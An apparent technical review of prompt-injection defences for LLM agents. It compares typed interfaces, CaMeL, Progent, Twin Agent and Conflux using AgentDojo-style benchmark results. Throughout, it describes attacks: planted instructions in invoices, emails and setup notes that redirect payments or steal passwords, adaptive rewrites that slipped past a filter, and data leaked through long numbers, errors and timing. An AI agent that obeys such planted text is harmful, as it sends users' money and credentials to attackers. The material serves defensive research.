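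Numbers can have the same problem. A whole number with 396 digits can encode 200 characters, and a capable model may be able to decode it, so a number needs a maximum. Even with a maximum, an attacker who can see repeated answers can combine them. Four numbers from 1 to 10,000 are enough to send out a 16-digit card number.

But the number of bits an attacker can communicate is a poor guide to the damage they can do. The answer to "pay €2 million?" is a single bit. An account number can carry at most about nine characters of text, and it's all the thief in the invoice example needs. A safe interface has to limit the consequences of each value as well as the number of values.

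### Passing only restricted types between models

In Willison's Dual LLM, the privileged model learns nothing about the contents of untrusted text, so it can't base a decision on them. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) relax this restriction with a typed interface in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*. The quarantined model may return whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no answers and items from a fixed list, singly or in short arrays. They built three agents this way and planted instructions in the text that each agent had to use.

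| Agent | Untrusted text | What the privileged model receives | Attack success rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | Customer reviews | Scores from 0 to 10 for support and relevance | 31.7% → 0% |
| Meeting scheduler | The other person's emails | Times from a fixed list of slots | 63.0% → 0% |
| Bug fixer | Bug reports | The type of bug, file numbers and line numbers | 98.9% → 0% |

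For the bug fixer, the software numbers all the files before the agent starts, because file names are free text, and the quarantined model identifies a file by its number. A planning model that has never seen the bug report then writes three possible plans for the repair. A judging model that has seen the report chooses the best plan but may return only the plan's number, so an attacker who writes the report can send at most 1.6 bits at this step. This design lowered the share of bugs fixed from 68.3% to 45.0%.

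These zeros are better evidence than a zero from a filter, because the design prevents a planted command from reaching the privileged model and the tests only confirm this. However, the guarantee does not cover false information, which Jacob and colleagues exclude from their definition of prompt injection. A hostile bug report can still direct the repair to the wrong file. The shopping agent reduces this risk by using the median score, which one dishonest review among many can hardly change.

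The guarantee also covers only text that passes through the interface. The shopping agent's privileged model still reads the rest of the product page, including the description, so the design is safe only if sellers are honest. The types themselves also leave a smaller gap. Jacob and colleagues keep arrays short so that an attacker can't encode text in them, but they set no maximum for whole numbers, so an attacker could encode text in a single long number instead.

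OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* also advises developers to use fixed lists and schemas for the data passed between an agent's steps. It says that structured outputs and isolation "greatly reduce, but don't fully remove" the risk. That caution is appropriate because a fixed schema can still contain a free-text field.

### JSON with free text inside it

*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (Cheng and Tsao, March 2026) tested an interface of this looser kind. The attacks came from a Microsoft competition in which people wrote emails meant to make an assistant send an unauthorised message. Cheng and Tsao ran 22,899 different attacks against a single agent on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, with GPT-5-mini as the model. Of these, 649 succeeded, and they then tested three defences against them.

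In one setup, a single agent had to summarise emails as JSON but kept its tool for sending email, and 92 attacks (14.18%) succeeded. In another, one agent read the emails and passed a summary to a second agent, and only the second could send email. Two attacks (0.31%) succeeded against this isolation, and none succeeded when it was combined with JSON output.

JSON alone probably did so much worse because the agent that read the hostile email could also send email. A hijacked agent could do the harm through that tool, whatever the format of its summary. The rate was highest, at 28.3%, when the attacker wanted the agent to send confidential budget figures.

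The figure of zero deserves less confidence than it seems to. The JSON contained a free-text summary of each email, and injected content leaked into 63.7% of the summaries. A small program looked for suspicious phrases but only recorded them, so every summary reached the agent that could send email. That agent didn't act on any of the injected content, but nothing in the structure prevented it. Cheng and Tsao nevertheless conclude that the defence holds "regardless of how convincing any individual injection payload is". They are more accurate in their list of limitations, where they acknowledge that they tested no attacks designed to survive the summary.

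A difference between two successes and none could easily be chance, and zero successes in 649 attacks is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.5%. The 649 attacks were selected because they had worked once, and the undefended agent would probably have resisted some of them on a second attempt. JSON may therefore not account for all of the fall from 100% to 14.18%. The advantage of isolation over JSON alone is too large to explain this way.

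### Limiting the length of free text

Fixed types are hard to design for open-ended work such as debugging, where nobody knows in advance what the privileged model will need to learn. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, July 2026) allows free text between the two models but keeps it very short. An Explore Agent reads everything but cannot act. A Safe Agent, which does act, receives only hints of at most 100 characters for debugging or 200 for office tasks. The Explore Agent can see the Safe Agent's work so far, so a hint needs to contain only what is missing for the next step. Another model screens each hint for injections.

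The design assumes that strong models are hard to hijack with a short text and that useful advice can often be short. On 232 debugging tasks, the defence cut the success rate of simple planted instructions from 97.0% to zero. The agent fixed 62.5% of the bugs, about the same as the 61.2% it fixed without the defence. When the two models could not communicate at all, they fixed none.

An adaptive attack did better. The researchers used a model to optimise short hostile hints against the Safe Agent, then planted text telling the Explore Agent to copy one of them word for word, which it did every time. The Safe Agent resisted every hint when tested on one hint and one next command, but over whole tasks it carried out the attacker's order in 11 of 232 cases (4.7%). One likely reason is that the limit applies to each hint, and the Explore Agent can send a new one at every step, so the hints could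 total 3,000 characters over 30 steps.

The hostile hints got past the screening model at least once in 57 tasks, and the attack succeeded in 11 of those, about a fifth. When Hu and colleagues repeated the 11 successful attacks five times each, none of the 55 attempts worked. They attribute the successes to randomness in the model, which may be right, but they acknowledge that any success is a security failure, and an attacker can also try again.

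100 characters can carry 657 bits by the measure used above, so Twin Agent is much closer to free text than to a typed interface. In a test with limits from 50 to 200 characters, longer hints made the agent more useful but also easier to attack. The length limit makes attacks rarer, as a good filter does, and the paper claims no formal guarantee.

### Requirements for a typed interface

Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, is a stricter way to handle a model's output. It treats every input format as a language and requires a program to check that the whole input belongs to that language before acting on any of it. A program that acts on partly checked input gives attackers small pieces of unintended behaviour that they can combine into an attack.

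von Hippel and Miyazono, in *AI Security is a LangSec Problem*, apply this to language models. Developers usually extend the parsers for model output one feature at a time and run them inside the main application, without isolation. Tools are often just as trusting. In one known kind of attack, a prompt injection makes the model write a hostile database command, and the database tool runs it as written. The tool should accept only commands from a small, safe language defined in advance.

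For the invoice assistant, that language could consist of a single record, which the quarantined model fills in after reading an invoice:

```
decision:  pay | hold | ask
supplier:  one of the 40 approved suppliers
amount:    whole number of cents, from 1 to 500,000
```

This record can carry about 26 bits, the same amount as four characters of free text. Whether it is a security boundary depends on six requirements. For each requirement, one of the systems above either fails it or narrowly meets it.

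1. **A trusted author writes the schema.** The finance department maintains the list of suppliers, and no program adds options copied from an invoice, since those would be free text under another name. A hostile schema can also weaken a model's safety training, and Cisco's *Bypassing OpenAI's Structured Outputs* reports a 4.25-fold increase in attack success from one such technique.
2. **Every type is finite.** The amount has a maximum, which the company's own code checks if the vendor's schema can't express it. There is no field for notes.
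3. **Every permitted value is harmless in an attacker's hands, or code checks it.** A wrong "hold" delays a payment, and a wrong "ask" wastes a few minutes of somebody's time. A wrong "pay" loses money, so code compares the supplier and amount with an open order. The account number comes from the supplier register and isn't in the record at all.
4. **No free text returns to the privileged model.** This includes error messages. von Hippel and Miyazono want parsers to explain what was wrong so that the model can try again, but an explanation that quotes the faulty output could carry the attacker's text. It should go only to the quarantined model.
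5. **The interface covers every action.** If the model that reads invoices can also send ordinary emails, a typed payment record won't stop it from sending the supplier list to a stranger. Anthropic allows at most 20 strict tools in one request, so a developer with 25 has to leave five unconstrained or divide the work.
6. **Code refuses malformed output.** It doesn't repair the output or guess what the model meant.

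The last requirement is easy to break by using a parser that repairs incomplete records. Suppose the token limit cuts off a record in the middle of the amount, so that 184000 cents becomes 1840. The closing bracket is missing, so a strict parser rejects the record. A lenient parser might add the bracket and accept it, and the system would then pay €18.40 instead of €1,840.

Capital letters can cause a worse mistake. Suppose one option is "hold for review", and the code pays unless the decision equals that phrase. If the service returns "hold for Review", which Anthropic warns can happen, the code pays the invoice. The code should pay only when the decision is exactly "pay" and refuse anything it doesn't recognise, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults.

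The company should also run these checks in its own code, even if the vendor already constrains the output. A check on three fields can be short enough for one person to read in full, while modern engines are complicated because they have to be fast. XGrammar-2, for instance, compares parts of different grammars to reuse stored answers, and a mistake there could let an invalid token through. When Li and colleagues tested a rival engine, llguidance, inside a popular server program, one model returned empty outputs.

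With these checks, the company can work out its worst case without knowing how well the model resists injections. If it relied on the record alone, an attacker who controlled the quarantined model could make the company pay an approved supplier up to €5,000 for each hostile invoice, or up to €250,000 for fifty. If every payment must match an open order, and paying closes the order, the attacker can at worst make the company pay too early for something it ordered, perhaps before the goods arrive.

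## Does enforcement outside the model hold, and what does it cost?

A company can calculate the worst case for an assistant that only fills in a payment record. CaMeL and Progent are meant for more general agents, which have dozens of tools and receive requests that no developer foresaw. Researchers mostly have to run experiments to find out how many attacks get past these systems' rules and how much ordinary work the rules prevent.

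### AgentDojo and the designers' own results

Most of the experiments use AgentDojo, which simulates banking, travel booking, workplace chat on Slack, and an office workspace with email, calendars and files. It gives the agent 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill saved in a file. Each of the four settings has a few attacker goals, such as sending money to a certain account. AgentDojo pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting, for a total of 629 cases. In each case, the tester plants an instruction in something the agent will read, and software checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's instruction.

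The usual attack is a fixed text, made to look like an important message from the user, with instructions to do something else first. It was public before CaMeL and Progent existed, so a good result against it, like one against any fixed list of attacks, doesn't show that a defence would stop new ones.

Narisetty and colleagues cite results that CaMeL's designers published. Using OpenAI's o3, the agent completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. With CaMeL, none of the attacks it is meant to stop succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

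Shi and colleagues, who built Progent, report that it cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% with GPT-4o, while the agent completed about as many tasks as before. In this test, they automatically approved every expansion of the agent's powers to imitate a careless user. The solver that compares old and new rules therefore blocked nothing, and the 1.0% depends on how well a language model writes the rules. When the initial rules stayed in force for the whole task, 2.5% of attacks succeeded.

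With a person reviewing the initial rules and every expansion of them, no attacks succeeded. The researchers assumed a reviewer who would never let the agent pay arbitrary recipients and would reject a rule that added a malicious address. Only 6% of rule changes needed approval, so the reviewer's workload would have been fairly light.

### Tests with attacks that adapt

Progent's designers tried three attacks on the model that writes its rules, which raised the attack success rate only slightly. Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both to run the agent and to write the rules. Their own attack disguised the harmful action as a routine step the user had already authorised, to try to get the rule-writing model to permit it.

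| Setting | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

This is weak evidence that Progent withstands an attacker who adapts. The adaptive attack did worse on average than the standard one, probably because the softer wording meant to fool the rule-writer also made the agent less likely to obey. The workspace results don't help compare defences, since the model ignored the planted orders there even with no defence. The remaining evidence comes from eight user tasks in each of two settings and a single attack written by hand. The three repetitions gave very similar results, but they don't show how Progent would do against a stronger attack.

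With Progent, the share of tasks that the agent completed under attack also fell here, from 45% to 27%, and each task took about 15 times as many model calls. Shi and colleagues saw no such drop in task completion with GPT-4o, so a small model is probably bad at writing the rules.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) included both systems in a larger test in *AutoDojo*. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro write planted texts and revise them six times for each target. Its only feedback was the number of times each text had worked, and it had no information about which defence was in place. They ran this attack against ten defences and five models on three of AgentDojo's settings, leaving out the workspace.

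One case closely resembles the invoice attack. The user asks the agent to pay a December bill, and the attacker controls part of the bill's text. The filter PIGuard removed the standard attack, which was an obvious instruction. Gemini then rewrote the bill, replacing the instruction with a notice that the payment destination had changed to the attacker's account number. PIGuard let it through, and the agent paid. Across all cases with GPT-4o-mini, attack success against PIGuard rose from zero to 28%.

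The same method achieved much less against CaMeL and Progent:

| Model | Tasks completed: no defence / Progent / CaMeL | Adaptive attack success: no defence / Progent / CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 67% / 63% / 26% | 52.4% / 7.7% / 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77% / 74% / 53% | 8.7% / 1.5% / 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% / 58% / 28% | 34.7% / 3.6% / 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89% / 79% / 39% | 16.5% / 4.6% / 0.5% |
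| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70% / 63% / 40% | 1.8% / 0.5% / 0.5% |

CaMeL let no attack through in banking or Slack with any model. All its failures were in travel, where it failed in at most seven of 140 cases. Shi and colleagues noticed that two of the travel attacks only steer the agent towards another legitimate hotel, and left them out of their own tests. Such attacks may explain CaMeL's few failures, since they can succeed through the agent's advice alone.

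CaMeL reduced task completion by 25 to 51 percentage points across the five models, far more than the seven points its designers found. Ma and colleagues used the designers' own code and policies, so the most likely reason for the difference is the choice of model. CaMeL requires a model to write a correct program for the whole task before seeing any of the data, which suits a reasoning model like o3 better than the small, fast models in this test. If that explains the difference, the loss should shrink as models improve, at least for tasks that a model can plan in advance.

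The row for Claude Haiku 4.5 supports training as a defence. With no defence added, the model resisted this attack about as well as GPT-5.4-mini did with CaMeL, and it completed more tasks. But six rounds of rewriting by an attacker who sees only successes is a mild test for a trained model. Better wording should make little difference against CaMeL, because its design already assumes that the attacker controls the model that reads the text. A stronger attacker would therefore probably gain more against Haiku than against CaMeL, although this test can't confirm it.

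### What a stronger test would need

An attacker who knows that CaMeL is running would look for gaps in the policy instead of refining the wording of an injected prompt. Narisetty and colleagues propose a test protocol that gives the attacker the policy and lets them optimise against it. The attacker would also try to forge the labels that record where data came from, deceive the people who approve actions, and leak information in ways the monitor doesn't track. Narisetty and colleagues say their next experiment is an attack that uses only permitted actions. Besides attack success, testers should measure how many tasks the agent completes and how often the system asks a person for approval.

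A failed attack also needs checking before anyone counts it as a success for the defence. *RAISED* (2026), which tests a method of training models to resist injection, tried the attack tool PISmith against several defended models. In most set-ups PISmith never succeeded, so it had no successes to learn from, and *RAISED* does not count these runs as evidence of robustness. Ma and colleagues' tests of Progent have a smaller problem of this kind. They developed their attacks while one model wrote Progent's rules, then measured them while a different model wrote the rules. An attacker who practised on the tested configuration might do better.

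Results on AgentDojo may not carry over to agents with broader tools. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and the central idea of CaMeL to agents that run shell commands, and found no measurable gain in security across five models. It limits this conclusion to its own adaptations, which replaced CaMeL's interpreter with a simple gate on commands. The result is still plausible, because a good rule is much harder to write for a shell command than for a tool with separate fields. AgentDojo's payment tool, for example, has one field for the recipient and another for the amount, and a rule can check each one. A shell command is a single piece of text that can do almost anything the user can do.

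### Wrong labels and the limits of a proof

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, offer a proof in place of another test. Their system records everyone whose information influenced an action, and allows the action only if each of them has permission to take it. If D is the set of people who influenced action a, and P(u, a) means that person u may do a, then

the system allows a only if P(u, a) holds for every u in D.

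Adding a person to D can only reduce what the agent may do. This would stop the invoice assistant from paying, as would the privilege-drop rule that David C recommends, but the system keeps the names of everyone involved instead of a single level of trust.

They also argue that such a check needs information from outside the model. Suppose a model reads the same text in two runs, including a memo that requests a payment. The finance director wrote the memo in one run, and a stranger wrote it in the other. A deterministic check that uses only the text must give the same answer both times, so it either allows the stranger's payment or blocks the director's. The record of who wrote the memo has to come from a source the memo's writer can't alter.

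The main theorem states that no action will exceed the permissions of anyone who influenced it. It holds if the system checks every relevant action, the permissions are current, the action that runs is the one the system checked, and the record of influence is complete. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt acknowledge how much depends on the last condition. If an employee copies a stranger's text into a new document and the system records only the employee as its author, the stranger is missing from the record and the theorem's guarantee no longer applies. Their AgentDojo runs covered only read-only tasks, so they provide no evidence about whether the system blocks harmful actions in practice.

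CaMeL and FIDES both depend on correct labels, and both treat a stranger's email as trusted if a user pastes it into a request. Narisetty and colleagues add that the deployed form of FIDES also treats unlabelled data as trusted, whereas a fail-safe default would treat it as untrusted. They think none of the systems they surveyed specifies well enough how labels are assigned. An attacker may find it easier to persuade an employee to forward a document than to defeat the check.

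### Leaks that bypass the labels

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers demonstrated two ways to leak information from their own system, one through an indirect dependency and the other through an error that the attacker triggers. The designers also discussed a timing leak, which their implementation reduces.

Indirect dependencies can arise in ordinary programs. Suppose a program opens a supplier's web page only if the company's bank balance is above €100,000. The program sends the supplier no private figures, so it passes a check on outgoing data. But the supplier can tell from its server logs whether the program opened the page, and so whether the balance was above that amount. Errors can leak information too. If hostile text makes a program fail only when some secret condition is true, an outsider expecting an email from the program can infer that the condition is true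 when the email doesn't arrive.

Each such event may reveal only one bit. At that rate an attacker would need 54 runs to learn a 16-digit card number, but a single run could reveal whether a company is about to accept an offer. To close these leaks, the monitor must track private data and every decision that depends on it. Narisetty and colleagues point out that this conflicts with keeping the monitor small enough to verify.

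### Harm that the rules permit

A monitor enforces whatever policy it has, including a bad one. Somebody has to write CaMeL's policies for each set of tools, and Ma and colleagues didn't test it on a second benchmark because that would have required extensive new policies. Progent avoids most of this work by having a language model write the rules, but their quality varies. On everyday tasks from the second benchmark, Progent reduced the success rate of attacks against GPT-4o-mini from 90.5% to 28.5%. The rules still let too many attacks through, and they were so strict that the agent completed only one of the 20 user tasks.

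Even well-written rules can permit an action that helps the attacker. In another benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues found that most of the remaining cases involved harmful tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of harmless ones. They doubt that a person could have told the tools apart without knowing in advance which to trust. When they used that knowledge to write rules by hand, the attack success rate fell to zero.

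Some harm requires no tool call. A user might ask the assistant to summarise the morning's post, and a hostile letter might make it report that the printing firm has changed banks. The assistant has only displayed text, but the finance director may then send the money personally. CaMeL's goals exclude this kind of harm, and Progent checks only tool calls. Labelling the parts of a summary that came from outside could warn the reader, but it wouldn't show whether those parts are true. The risk grows as people act on more agent-written text, and neither system's attack success rate includes it.

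### Tasks that depend on instructions in the data

AgentDojo is an easy test for defences that fix the plan early. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan because of something it reads. All 60 tasks in their own benchmark, which cover shopping, software repositories and daily life, require this. They also contain useful instructions from third parties. For example, a checkout page may tell the agent to log in first, and the agent may then have to fetch a one-time code from the user's email. The average task takes 7.1 steps, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo.

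| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | With Progent | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52% | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% | 13% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 3% | 0% |

No attack succeeded against CaMeL, but it also finished no tasks, so an attacker had little to hijack. Li and colleagues attribute its failure to finish tasks to its fixed program, which can't include steps that the agent discovers later. Progent can add permissions during a task, but with about 33 tools to choose from, it often set the wrong permissions. Over a long task, these mistakes built up until it had blocked almost every useful tool. The benchmark uses AgentDojo's fixed attack, so it measures usefulness far better than security.

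The comparison is somewhat unfair to systems that rely on a person's approval. Many agents stopped to ask for confirmation, so Li and colleagues instructed them all to finish without asking. CaMeL might complete some of these tasks with suitable policies and a user willing to keep answering requests for approval, but the user would then make many of the decisions.

The trained model Meta-SecAlign completed 55% of the tasks, and 9.0% of attacks against it succeeded. Li and colleagues conclude that training may be the more practical approach for open-ended work. That is hard to dispute on usefulness but looks optimistic on security, because Nasr and colleagues successfully attacked the same model in 96% of cases on AgentDojo.

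Software development shows why this is difficult. Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to get an unfamiliar project running. The project's setup notes list packages to install, a settings file to copy and a script to run. The agent's task is to follow these notes, but anyone who can edit them can add a command that steals the developer's passwords.

CaMeL could write a program that reads the notes, but it would have to do so before it had access to the commands in them. If the program included a step to run those commands, a sensible policy would block that step because they came from an untrusted file. FIDES would have the same problem once the agent read the notes. Progent could propose new rules for the commands, but a person would have to recognise the bad one among several that look equally technical.

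Error messages cause the same problem, because an agent has to act on them to repair anything. *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a mismatch of authority, in which a testing service is allowed to report a failure but not to decide what happens to the developer's files.

Wang and colleagues built a benchmark called AgentPI for tasks in which an agent must act on what it reads, such as following a configuration file or choosing between two actions based on a document's contents. None of the eight defences they tested was trustworthy, useful and fast at the same time. Defences that monitor the agent's actions used up to three times the resources of an undefended agent, or refused so early that the agent was useless for complex tasks.

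A narrower check can let the agent complete more of its tasks. ROPE, a later system by Ma and other researchers, traces only the sensitive arguments of a call, such as a payment's recipient, and blocks the call if their values came from untrusted content. The agent can still change its plan. With ROPE, GPT-4o-mini completed 43% of Li and colleagues' tasks, compared with 47% without it, and 2.9% of adaptive attacks succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Flash's completion rate fell further, from 37% to 25%. ROPE's designers also ran this test themselves, so an independent one would be useful. ROPE would provide limited help with the setup notes, because the sensitive argument there is the command itself, which has to come from the file.

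### Approval, narrower tasks and sandboxes

Supporters of outside enforcement have three main answers to tasks like these, and each one returns some of the work to people.

One option is to ask the user to approve any action that depends on untrusted text. This works best when requests are rare and the user can check the answer independently. A finance director who adds two suppliers a month can call each one on a known number. A developer who has to approve every command in a set of notes usually has nothing to check it against, and will soon start clicking "yes" without checking. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the share of dangerous commands they refused had fallen to about 5% after 50 requests. In Progent's tests on AgentDojo, 6% of rule changes needed approval, but most plans in AgentDojo are clear from the start. Open-ended tasks would presumably produce more requests,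 and the approver would understand fewer of them.

Users can also reduce the risk by making their requests more specific. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user leaves to outside text. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, the adaptive attack succeeded in 32% of cases when the user specified the action in full, 61% when some details came from a document, and 79% when the document determined the action itself. The last group contains only 24 cases, but the difference is large. "Pay €1,840 to the printing firm's registered account" is safer than "deal with the post", and a simple rule can enforce it, but the user has to do much of the work the agent was supposed to save.

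Changing the order of an agent's work can also help. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt suggest that an agent act before it reads untrusted material, or read the material in a separate branch whose contents don't affect the action. For example, an assistant could pay last week's approved invoices before it opens today's email. This has very little downside, but it doesn't protect a payment that depends on today's email.

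The third answer is a sandbox, which limits what the agent can reach if it follows a hostile instruction. For the unfamiliar project, a developer could give the agent a disposable copy of the code on a separate machine with no passwords, and allow connections only to the sites that supply the packages. A malicious command could then ruin the copy, but there would be no credentials to steal. Somebody has to build and maintain this environment, and the packages may be malicious. The finished code eventually leaves the sandbox, so the developer must also review it for anything an attacker caused the agent to add.

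That arrangement suits programming because most of the work can happen on a copy. It helps the invoice assistant much less, because a payment is only useful if it takes effect outside the sandbox.
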